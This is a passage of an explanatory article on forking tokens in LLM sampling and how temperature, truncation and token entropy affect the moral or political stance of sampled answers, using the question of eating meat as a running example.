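# Forking tokens and where a sampled answer commits to its moral or political stance

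## How a sampled answer is produced and what its stance is

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, the software around it draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again on the extended text. Because the draws are random, the same model can give two different answers to the same question. On a moral or political question, the two answers may take opposite sides, so it is useful to know at which step they diverged.

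One claim is that sampled answers to the same question diverge at very few steps, with an opening "Yes" or "No" as the obvious candidate, and that the hundreds of words after it follow almost automatically. This matters in practice because engineers routinely set thresholds that keep unlikely words out of an answer. If the side an answer takes depends on a few words, the thresholds can change that side only at those words. The question "Is it wrong to eat meat? Answer and explain." serves as an example.

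### From raw scores to a word

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand in the account of Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, which sets out the subject for readers who know probability theory. Given the meat question and nothing else, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

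p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the score of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can usually set. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between scores matter. If two tokens' scores differ by g (the logit gap), the higher-scoring token is exp(g/T) times as likely as the other.

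Suppose that only three tokens have any real chance of opening the answer: "Yes", "No", and "There", the last as the start of something like "There is no agreement on this". With invented scores of 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Opening token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" | 3 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "Yes" | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
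| "No" | 1 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability, but "No" is more than ten times as likely to be the first token at T = 2 as at T = 0.5.

The model outputs a probability distribution, and a separate decoding step picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in the example every answer would open with "There". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to a dart that lands with equal chance anywhere on a line of length one, where each token has a segment as long as its probability. "There" has the longest segment, but at T = 1 the dart lands outside it one time in three.

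The software then appends the drawn token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the second position. After "No", a comma or a full stop is likely; after "There", "is" or "are" is likely. An early draw thus changes the odds for every later one. Apart from a little numerical noise added by servers, two runs of one prompt differ only because the random draws differ, since the scores for the opening token are the same both times. Over a long answer, an exact repeat becomes very unlikely. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.45 at each of seven steps, all seven would be drawn in only about one run in 270.

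Most systems also alter the distribution before drawing a token. At each step, a truncation rule removes unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The main rules are top-k, nucleus (also called top-p) and min-p. The settings a chatbot uses are often unknown. By Aboulalaâ's account, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1.0 by default, and several frontier models now reject any change to the sampling settings. DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, while the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings those products use.

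### What counts as a stance

The stance of an answer is its position on the question: for, against, or no commitment. In the running example, the proposition is that eating meat is wrong, so an answer that opposes eating meat counts as "for". "No commitment" covers answers that lay out both sides without choosing one, as well as outright refusals.

Two answers can differ in nearly every word and share a stance. Take these two, both invented:

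- "Yes. Animals raised for meat suffer, and most people can eat well without it."
- "I think it is wrong. Cattle farming heats the planet, and beans would feed more of us."

Even the reasons differ, yet both answers are for the proposition. Now a second pair:

- "Yes. Animals feel pain, and that matters morally, so people should stop eating them."
- "No. Animals feel pain, and that matters morally, but people may eat them if farms treat them well."

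A program that compared the words would rate these two answers as much more alike than the first two, even though their stances are opposed. How much the text varies from run to run is therefore a poor measure of how much the position varies. A person, or a second language model when there are thousands of answers, has to read them and code their stances.

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) give an example of such coding in *VAL-Bench*. They drew about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt in each pair asks a model to explain why it believes one side, and the other asks the same for the opposite side. They gave the model that drafted the prompts a worked example, in which one prompt asks why people are right to be shocked at the eating of horses and the other asks why raising horses for meat is a legitimate practice. The judge model, Gemma-3-27B-it, reads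 both answers, summarises the core position of each, flags refusals, and scores the agreement from −2 to 2. The guidelines for the human annotators make the same distinction as the two pairs above by treating people who call something wrong for different reasons as agreeing on the core position.

The judge is decent but not perfect. On pairs of answers constructed to agree, human annotators gave an average consistency score of 99 out of 100, while the judge gave 81.5. On answers written as refusals, the humans marked every answer in their sample as a refusal, and the judge flagged about 85% of the full set. Style affected the judge less, and its scores moved by less than four points when Gupta and colleagues had a model rewrite the answers to be shorter and plainer.

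In the benchmark's main result, consistency rates range from about 10% to about 80% across models. These rates mostly reflect the effect of framing rather than random variation between runs, because the two prompts in each pair push in opposite directions and the chat models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives a better idea of how far coding can be trusted on moral questions. Huang put twenty moral dilemmas to ten frontier models at temperature 1. In one part of the experiment, the models stated in their own words what they would do, and judge models coded each answer as one course of action, the other, or no clear commitment, with refusals recorded separately. Judges from two model families gave the same code to 99.3% of the answers that both scored. They agreed on the course of action in all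 22,471 answers that both coded as committed, and all 159 disagreements were about whether an answer committed at all.

So a judge model can tell "for" from "against" almost without error, at least on material like this, but is less reliable at separating either from "no commitment". That distinction will probably matter more for the meat question. Huang's prompts described two courses of action and asked for a decision, and 97.5% of the answers gave one. A bare "Is it wrong?" leaves more room to hedge. For example, an answer might say "Factory farming is wrong, but eating meat as such is not". Read strictly, this is against the proposition, but a coder who considers the meat most people actually eat could class it as for, and a cautious coder would class it as no commitment. Any of these rules is workable if applied consistently, but two experiments with different rules may report different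 stances for identical text.

Dropping the third category would not solve the problem. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a study of how negated wording shifts moral verdicts, criticizes forced-choice measurement for recording only binary answers. A model that would have hedged in free text is then recorded as supporting or opposing.

### Stance share

With a coding rule in place, one can ask the meat question a hundred times and count the answers that take each stance. The stance share is the fraction of sampled answers to one prompt that take a given stance. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The true share of "for" is the sum of these probabilities over every possible answer that is for. There are too many possible answers to list, so experimenters estimate the share from samples.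 With 100 samples and a true share of 30%, the estimate will typically be off by four or five percentage points, so a small shift reported by an experiment may be sampling error.

The probability that two runs take different stances is one minus the sum of the squared shares. If the opening token in the table settled the stance entirely, with "There" leading to no commitment, two runs would disagree about 49% of the time at T = 1 and about 23% of the time at T = 0.5. A single greedy answer would show neither the shares nor the rate of disagreement.

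Real models can be much less divided than this. In the parts of his experiment that forced a binary answer, Huang measured how abruptly each model switches from one verdict to the other as its leaning, rated separately on a scale from −1 to 1, crosses the midpoint. With the temperature always at 1, the width of that switch ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across models and reasoning settings. At the narrow end, a model gives the same verdict almost every time unless the dilemma is nearly a tie for it. At the wide end, its verdict varies from sample to sample over a broad range of cases. Randomness in word choice therefore may or may not change the stance.

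Many published percentages look like stance shares but measure something else. For instance, *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that models on average judged 34% of a collection of statements about the treatment of animals, including meat, to be morally wrong. This is a share of different statements, not of repeated runs on the same statement. A model could reach 34% even if it gave each statement the same verdict on every run, and its stance shares would then all be 0% or 100%.

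A stance share is a frequency, not a degree of conviction. Aboulalaâ warns that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimated frequency and should not be read as belief in a proposition, and the same caution applies to shares built from such probabilities. If 30% of answers call meat-eating wrong, that describes what users will receive, but not whether the model has anything that deserves to be called a view.

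### The argument about a few decisive tokens

The claim from the beginning can now be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Some single tokens decide outcomes. Swap such a token for another probable one, and the answers that grow from that point end up somewhere else. (Researchers call these forking tokens.)
2. For the stance of a moral or political answer, such tokens are few and come early, typically at the opening token, the first token of the visible answer.
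3. After them the stance is nearly fixed: let the model finish the text a hundred times from there, and almost all hundred answers take the same side.
4. A truncation rule acts on one token at a time, and only on unlikely tokens.

If these premises are all true, thresholds change an answer's stance only when they remove a token at one of those few points. Each premise could be false while the others hold, so each is tested separately below. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and questions of fact, so part of the testing is to judge how well it carries over to a question like the one about meat.

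Suppose the opening token settles the stance in the invented example. At T = 1, the shares are then 66.5% no commitment, 24.5% for and 9% against. A threshold that removes "No" from the first position eliminates the "against" answers, and rescaling raises the other two shares to 73.1% and 26.9%. Thirty tokens later, the same threshold might remove "goats" as an option in a sentence about farm animals and leave "pigs" and "cattle", which would change the wording but not the shares.

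The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because truncation is common in long answers. Aboulalaâ puts the combined probability of the implausible tokens at a few percent per step. At 3%, an untruncated answer of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one of them (the chance of avoiding them all is 0.97^500, less than one in a million). A threshold that removes those tokens therefore changes nearly every long answer somewhere. If the stance is settled after the first few words, these changes don't affect it. If it is still open at the 50th or 200th token, many small removals could add up to a different position, even if no single one looks decisive.

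## What a forking token is and how resampling finds one

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed the first premise as a hypothesis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and built a method to test it. In their opening example, a model answers the question "Who is the current British head of state?" by first stating the year. It then names Queen Elizabeth if it wrote 2021 and King Charles if it wrote 2024.

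A forking token is a token whose replacement by another probable token sharply changes the outcome distribution. The outcome distribution is the share of each final answer when the model finishes the text many times from that point. For the meat question, the outcomes are the three stances, and the outcome distribution before the first token is the stance shares.

The word "probable" rules out trivial cases. A strange enough word can change the course of nearly any text. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a coconut" will differ from one that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel", but no model is likely to write the first. Bigelow and colleagues were looking for forks that occur in ordinary sampling. Some of these are easy to guess, like the year. Others may occur at words that carry almost no meaning, such as "that" in place of "who", if the model happens to associate one wording with a particular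 outcome.

A fork depends on the texts that would have followed the other tokens, so finding one requires generating those texts and seeing how they end. Reading the answer alone won't reveal its forks. Uncertainty about the next token doesn't identify a fork either, because the candidates may be close in meaning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports such a case with "company" and "company's".

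### Resampling from every position

The method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from one complete answer, the base path, which is normally the greedy answer. At each position, the software selects up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5%. For each of these tokens, it cuts the base path at that position, appends the token, and has the model write 30 continuations. A second model extracts the final answer from each finished text. On a moral question, it would code the stance.

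A 200-token answer with an average of one and a half probable tokens per position needs 9,000 continuations. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that one base path takes about a million tokens, which cost roughly two dollars at the prices they paid.

Two quantities summarize the results. The first is the outcome distribution for one token w at position t:

o_t,w = Σ p(s | w) · R(s)

The sum runs over the continuations s. p(s | w) is the probability of a continuation given the base path before position t and then the token w, and R(s) is a list with a 1 for the outcome that the continuation reaches and a 0 for every other outcome. The second quantity is the outcome distribution at position t before the model has drawn a token there:

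o_t = Σ p(w) · o_t,w

Here the sum runs over the tokens, each weighted by its probability p(w) at that position.

The formula for o_t,w is exact if s runs over every possible continuation. With 30 sampled continuations, a plain average is the right estimate, because sampling already produces likely continuations more often. Bigelow and colleagues describe their histograms as weighted by the probability of each sample. If they applied those weights to the drawn samples, they counted each continuation's probability twice, and the effective sample size was below 30.

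The table shows how the two quantities relate for the meat question. The opening probabilities come from the earlier example at T = 1, and the stance shares for the answers that follow each opening are invented.

| Opening token | Probability | For | Against | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" | 66.5% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| "Yes" | 24.5% | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| "No" | 9.0% | 5% | 85% | 10% |
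| Before any token (o_1) | | 35.8% | 15.3% | 48.9% |

The first three rows are o_1,w for the three openings. The last row is their weighted average. For example, the share of "for" is 0.665 × 20% + 0.245 × 90% + 0.09 × 5% = 35.8%. If the model draws "Yes", the outcome distribution at the second position, o_2, is the "Yes" row (90% for, 4% against and 6% no commitment), so this one token raises the share of "for" by 54 percentage points.

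If the model draws "There" instead, the share of "for" falls from 35.8% to 20% and the share of "no commitment" rises from 48.9% to 70%. This change is much smaller, although the position and the alternatives are the same. A greedy base path opens with "There", so anyone who looked only at how o_t changes along that path would see a modest change at the position where answers of all three kinds diverge.

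If a token has probability p, drawing it changes the share of any outcome by (1 − p) times the difference between that share after the token and its average after the alternatives. A large jump in o_t therefore requires the alternatives to have had substantial combined probability. A token with a probability of 97% can move a stance share by at most three percentage points.

### Two tests for a fork

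With a few dozen samples per token, the curve of o_t along an answer is jagged, so Bigelow and colleagues used two statistical tests to decide which jumps are real.

The first is change-point detection, a standard technique for finding abrupt shifts in a series of measurements. They reduce each outcome distribution to a single number, its Euclidean distance from the distribution at the start of the answer. To calculate it, they square the difference for each outcome, add the squares, and take the square root. A program then splits the resulting curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates how probable a break is at each token. An answer counts as having a change point if the evidence favours at least one break over none by more than nine to one.

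Bigelow and colleagues report that this test gives many false alarms on answers where little changes, because the program rescales the curve and so magnifies small wobbles. They adjusted the noise settings by hand to reduce the problem. The test can also miss a reversal of stance, the kind of fork one would want to find on a moral question, because it measures only the distance from the start. Suppose the model begins evenly split between "for" and "against", the text then settles on "for", and a single later token reverses it to "against". Both settled states are equally far from the even split, so the curve stays flat.

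The second test, survival analysis, covers the alternatives to each base-path token. The technique comes from medicine and engineering, where researchers estimate how long a patient or machine lasts before some event. Here the event is drawing a token that leads to a very different outcome distribution. The hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of all tokens whose outcome distributions differ from the base-path token's by more than a threshold distance. The main results use a threshold of 0.6, which for a question with two possible answers means a shift of about 42 percentage points from one answer to the other.

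In the meat example with a greedy base path, "Yes" and "No" are at distances of 0.95 and 0.97 from "There", both well above 0.6. The hazard at the first position is therefore 24.5% + 9.0% = 33.5%. The second test shows a large risk where the first would show a modest step.

To get from hazards to the chance of staying on course for the whole answer, one has to combine them. Bigelow and colleagues print this formula:

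S(t) = 1 − h(1) · h(2) · … · h(t)

It can't be what they computed. Suppose that a second hazard of 10% follows the first one of 33.5%. The formula gives a survival of 66.5% after the first token and 96.7% after the second, so survival would go up with each new danger. A single token with no hazard at all would set it to 100%. The standard form, which Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis*, give in their review of the field, multiplies the chances of escaping each hazard:

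S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

This gives 66.5% and then 59.9%. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2025) still had the faulty formula when it appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. But its plotted curves fall over the course of the answer, and its average survival rates are far below 100%, so probably the results follow the standard form and only the printed equation is wrong.

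### What GPT-3.5 did on seven tasks

Bigelow and colleagues analysed responses from one model, the completion version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract the final answers. They took about 30 items from each of seven tasks. On six of the tasks, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", so the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items with a change point | Mean survival to the end |
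|---|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several linked facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| AQuA | Solve word problems, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Solve word problems, free answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| StoryCloze | Write a five-sentence story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
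| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after some flips | 0% | 0.20 |

The clearest example is a HotpotQA question that required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, as a step towards the answer. For the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct, though there was plenty of uncertainty. The 34th token was "Mia", the start of the name Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara as the answer. When the token at that position was "Robin" instead, the continuations ended very differently. Asking the model for its confidence at the end would have given a figure near 100%, with no indication that the correct answer had been the most common one for 33 tokens.

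In other cases the fork is at a token that seems harmless. In one word problem, the model had written "weekly consumption" and the next token was either an opening parenthesis or the word "by". After the parenthesis the most common answer was $3,528, and after "by" it was $504. (Both are wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most common one at the start and disappeared along the way.)

So premise 1 is right if it claims only that forking tokens exist. It is harder to tell from the table how common they are, because a figure like 63% could easily be off by nine points with 30 items, and because the change points are of different kinds. In many LastLetter answers, several outcomes remain likely until the model writes the answer itself, so a change point there shows little more than that the answer is fixed once written. The Mia Sara case is more informative because the decisive token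 comes in a reasoning step, well before the final answer.

CoinFlip's 0% is weak evidence that yes/no answers don't fork, even though it is the one task whose answers are "Yes" or "No". The items are very easy for GPT-3.5 (one person flips the coin, another doesn't, is it still heads up?), and the final answer is practically certain from the first token, which leaves nothing to fork. The "Yes" or "No" also came after the reasoning, whereas an opening "Yes" on the meat question comes before it. Even if one CoinFlip item in ten had a change point, a sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time.

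StoryCloze is the task closest to a moral question in that neither ending is correct. Only 7% of its items had a change point. In many items, the outcome distribution drifted gradually from one ending towards the other, which Bigelow and colleagues saw far more often in StoryCloze than in the other tasks. A story accumulates details that suit one ending better. An essay on eating meat might accumulate considerations in the same way, in which case no single token would account for its stance.

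The survival column looks more alarming than the change-point column, but many small hazards can produce low survival. Even CoinFlip, which has no change points, has a mean survival of 0.20. Thirty tokens with a hazard of 5% each give a survival of about 21%, yet each moves the outcome distribution by no more than five points. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures across items and concluded that the tests detect different forks. Low survival also doesn't mean that most fresh answers end differently. Survival is measured along one base path, and a fresh answer usually leaves that path within a few words through a harmless change of wording.

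Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forking tokens are simply unlikely tokens that divert the model. They found little relation between a token's probability and forking, and if anything, the most likely change points had high token probabilities. This fits poorly with the rule that a near-certain token can't change the outcome distribution much. Perhaps the program sometimes places a change one token late. For example, the token "Sara" is nearly certain after "Mia", but the fork has already happened by then. The program may also mistake small changes for forks.

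These results all come from a model several generations old. The 2024 study described the model's behaviour as considerably more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest, but part of that chaos could be sampling error because the study used 30 samples per token.

### Smooth curves with a few breaks

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples in *Forking Fast*. They used two smaller open-weight models with eight billion parameters each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an ordinary chat model, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. They tested both on 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a reduced version of the exam benchmark in the table above. At every token for Llama and every sentence for the DeepSeek model, they drew 200 continuations for each probable token. They increased this to 1,000 for two questions.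 The main dataset took 1.77 billion tokens.

With this many samples, most of the jaggedness disappears. The outcome distribution is flat or drifts slowly over long stretches, with a few sharp breaks between them. A plot made from 20 samples for the same question shows jumps everywhere, and you can't tell by eye which are real.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues also tested whether the jumps are sampling noise. If every continuation is an independent draw, the error of an estimated share should fall as one over the square root of the number of samples. If the true share is 50% and only one token is probable, the typical error is about 9 percentage points with 30 samples, 3.5 with 200, and 1.5 with 1,000. To check this, they split their samples into separate batches and measured how far the batches disagreed. On a logarithmic scale, the disagreement fell with a slope of −0.49, close to the predicted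 −0.5. Nearly all the small fluctuations along an answer thus come from sampling, rather than from the model's final answer changing with every word.

This strengthens the idea that a few tokens are decisive, since it removes the suspicion that every token forks a little. It also gives a rough idea of how rare large forks are. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured a fork by total variation distance, which for two possible answers is the change in one answer's share. They tested how well the method handles large forks on 35 questions with a jump above 0.15 and 21 with a jump above 0.20. Apparently, most of the 100 questions had no token that caused a jump above 0.20.

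Forks are also very local. When the researchers sampled only at every 16th token, the error in their estimates near the forks was more than twice as large as when they sampled at every fourth. Estimates in the flat stretches suffered less. Someone looking for an answer's commitment point can therefore save money by sampling sparsely in the flat stretches, but has to sample densely where the distribution moves. The study includes a statistical shortcut that finds the breaks and pools neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, the shortcut improved the estimates about as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples would have. It helped with moderate forks, but at the largest ones it did slightly worse than the raw data.

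Bigelow, Zur and colleagues state considerable limits to their work. They tested two small models on one kind of question, with four answer options and a fifth category for everything else. They capped continuations at 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model. They leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models, longer texts and open-ended outcomes, which cover most of what matters for an essay on a moral question. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication. The square-root result should still hold, because probability theory predicts it for independent samples. The smoothness of the curves is an empirical finding and could differ in other settings.

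### From exam questions to moral ones

Neither study set out to test moral or political questions. Both drew items from MMLU, which includes moral disputes and politics among its many subjects, so they may have tested a few. But those are exam questions with one answer marked correct, and neither study reports results for them separately. No published study seems to have run this kind of token-by-token analysis on open questions where the outcome is the stance of the answer. In the closest experiment, from *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a love story about a nurse and compared the stories that followed different openings. When the opening left the nurse's gender unstated, the model mostly wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Making the nurse male in the opening produced more same-sex couples, while making the nurse female changed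 little.

These are outcome distributions in the sense used here, and they show one small change of wording shifting a socially charged outcome while another barely changes it. But a character's gender isn't a stance, and Rios-Sialer chose the openings to compare instead of testing every probable token. Even after an opening that mentioned the "nurse and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the story so that the nurse was a woman. An explicit word at the start didn't always determine what came later, which is a reason to be cautious about premise 3.

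In work on moral dilemmas, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge model to mark "early commitment", roughly a verdict that appears in the first third of the analysis, before any weighing of the other side. This measures when the verdict appears in the text. Only resampling would show whether the verdict was already certain at the first token or could still have been reversed after it appeared. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and *Thought Branches* (2025) resample whole sentences in a model's reasoning, a related technique with a coarser unit.

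The results may not carry over unchanged to moral questions. In the exam tasks, a fork often changes a fact or a number that the rest of the answer relies on. Once the text names the wrong actress, everything that correctly follows from her name is wrong too. Moral considerations constrain the conclusion less. The sentence "Animals feel pain" can lead to "so people should stop eating them" or to "but people may eat them if farms treat them well". Moral answers therefore probably have fewer forks of the Mia Sara kind in the middle, and their outcome probably depends more on the tokens that state or announce the verdict. This is a guess, but a few dozen base paths could test it at about two dollars each.

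The 5% floor is a more specific problem with both studies. They never sample alternatives with a probability below 5%, which are roughly the tokens that truncation rules delete. A nucleus threshold of 0.95, the value that DeepSeek reports, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and drops the rest, so at temperature 1 no dropped token can have a probability above 5%. A top-k rule that keeps 50 tokens drops only tokens with a probability below 2%. The two studies measure what happens when a model picks its second or third choice, but they contain almost no direct evidence about what happens when a rule removes much less likely tokens.

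At a single position, a floor that leaves out tokens with a combined probability of m changes the estimated outcome distribution by at most m. Suppose that on the meat question "There" has a probability of 71%, "Yes" 25% and "No" 4%, with the same stance shares after each opening as before. The true share of "against" is then 11.5%. An analysis that skips "No" and rescales the other two gives 8.4%. The error is only about three points, but that is more than a quarter of the true "against" share.

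The bound on m is less reassuring when probability is spread over many tokens. The floor applies to each token separately, so if twenty openings had a probability of 4% each, the analysis would skip 80% of all answers. Small omissions could also add up over a long answer, and the survival rates don't capture this because their hazards leave out the same tokens. If some of those rare tokens lead to a different stance, the true survival rates are lower than the reported ones. Sampling thirty continuations for each of the fifty most likely openings would close the gap for the opening token, at least, and would take only 1,500 answers.

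## Why a high-entropy token need not be a point of decision

Researchers use "forking token" in two senses. In Forking Paths Analysis, it is a token that changes the final answer, and finding one takes thousands of continuations. In much of the work on training models to reason, it is any token at a position where the model is very uncertain which token comes next. Measuring that uncertainty takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the probabilities. If both senses covered the same tokens, one could find the forks in a moral answer by checking the model's uncertainty at each token.

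The number is the token entropy, the spread of the next-token distribution at one position:

H = Σ p(v) · log₂(1/p(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and the result is in bits. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain, 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely, and 3 bits if eight are. For the opening of the meat answer, it is 0.64 bits at T = 0.5, 1.20 bits at T = 1 and 1.47 bits at T = 2.

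The formula for H uses only the tokens' probabilities, so H doesn't depend on what the tokens mean or how the texts after them end. Entropy is also a property of the position rather than the token drawn there, so "Yes" and "No" have the same entropy when they are alternatives at the same step.

### Where the entropy is in mathematical reasoning

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did much to popularize the entropy sense in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and computed the entropy at more than a million tokens. Just over half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine-learning code, 0.672 is 0.97 bits.

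The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Those with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore called the high-entropy tokens forks.

One test of the idea used one temperature for the fifth of positions with the highest entropy and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense.

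Part of this result is arithmetic. If one token at a position has a probability of 99.9% and another has 0.1%, halving the temperature changes almost nothing, because the first token was already nearly certain. Doubling it raises the chance of the unlikely token from one in 1,000 to about one in 33, and a long answer has thousands of such positions. We would expect both effects at low-entropy positions whether or not the high-entropy ones decide anything. The loss of accuracy from cooling the high-entropy positions is more informative, since it shows that the choices there matter collectively, though not that any single one settles an answer.

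The training result attracted more attention. In this kind of training, a model answers problems, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. Wang, Yu and colleagues restricted the updates to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks compares as follows:

| Model | Updates on all tokens | Updates on the top 20% by entropy |
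|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |

On AIME 2025 alone, the largest model went from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training only on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

So the model has most to learn from this training at the high-entropy minority of tokens. But how much a token contributes to learning doesn't measure how much the answer depends on it. An update changes the score of a drawn token in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 99.9% contributes almost nothing, even if the whole answer depends on it. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (May 2026) still defines "decision points" in its formal setup simply as positions above an entropy threshold.

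### What else high-entropy tokens do

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified tokens by what they do instead of how uncertain they are. They collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Any token inside one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", counts as a planning token, and every other token counts as an execution token.

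Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others marked a choice of phrasing or a variation in a calculation that left the approach unchanged.

The two findings are compatible because planning tokens are rare. If more than half of them fall in the top 30% of tokens by entropy, a planning token is at least about 1.7 times as likely to be there as an average token. High entropy is therefore a clue that a token is involved in planning, but most high-entropy tokens are not planning tokens.

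Planning isn't the same as deciding the outcome either. The token "Mia" led GPT-3.5 to the wrong actress, but it belongs to no planning phrase and would count as execution. The 10% figure may also be too low, since Wang, Xu and colleagues describe their phrase list as precise but not exhaustive. Their study does establish that high entropy has several causes.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate some of these causes exactly. They divide the vocabulary into connectives and formatting on one side and everything else, which they call content, on the other. If s is the total probability of the connective side, the entropy splits into three parts:

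H = H(connective or content) + s · H(which connective) + (1 − s) · H(which content)

In a constructed example, one position has an open choice of connective but almost no uncertainty about content (0.12 bits), while another has little uncertainty about connectives but much more about content (1.93 bits). The first position has the higher total entropy, so by that measure it is the larger fork, even though its content is nearly settled. In mathematics-trained and distilled models, uncertainty about connectives and formatting accounted for the high entropy at 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy.

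The connective chosen at a high-entropy position can affect what follows. In one distilled model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that knowing the connective removed about 1.2 bits of uncertainty about the first content word after it. After "Animals feel pain", for example, the connectives "so" and "therefore" probably lead to the same stance, while "but" probably leads to a different one.

### Entropy measured against outcomes

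In 2026, several groups compared tokens' entropy with their effect on the outcome, nearly always on mathematics. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions from a seven-billion-parameter model, replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice, and let the model finish with greedy decoding. They counted a token as pivotal if replacing it made the final answer wrong. They then ranked the tokens of 500 solutions by entropy and by two scores that estimate how much disturbing a token changes the final answer. At every cut-off, the top tokens by entropy included a smaller share of the pivotal tokens than the top tokens by either score.

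This is the most direct evidence that the two senses differ, but it probably overstates how much. It counts swaps to the runner-up even when the runner-up is so unlikely that sampling would almost never choose it. The test is also noisy because it uses one greedy continuation per swap, which can't distinguish a change in the odds from a single unlucky path.

Entropy does carry some information about outcomes. In *TIDE* (2026), Zhang, Min and colleagues labelled pivotal tokens with a judge model and with a resampling test. They then tested different scores by measuring the chance that a pivotal token scores higher than an ordinary one. A score for how far training had moved the next-token distribution reached 0.68, and multiplying it by entropy raised this to 0.80. They didn't report a result for entropy alone. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) looks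 at whole turns of an AI agent and reports that 79.2% of the turns it identifies as forks had above-average entropy.

The most useful experiment for questions about stance is in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), by Yeo, Kang and colleagues. They took correct and incorrect solutions to 20 mathematics problems for each of two Qwen models. In each solution they selected a stretch of 32 tokens with high average entropy and a nearby one with low average entropy, and had the model write 64 continuations from the start of each. For the smaller model, the results were:

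| Original solution | Start of stretch | Tokens shared by two continuations, on average | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Low entropy | 29.1 of 32 | 57.8% |
| Correct | High entropy | 4.1 of 32 | 39.0% |
| Incorrect | Low entropy | 27.8 of 32 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | High entropy | 7.3 of 32 | 16.3% |

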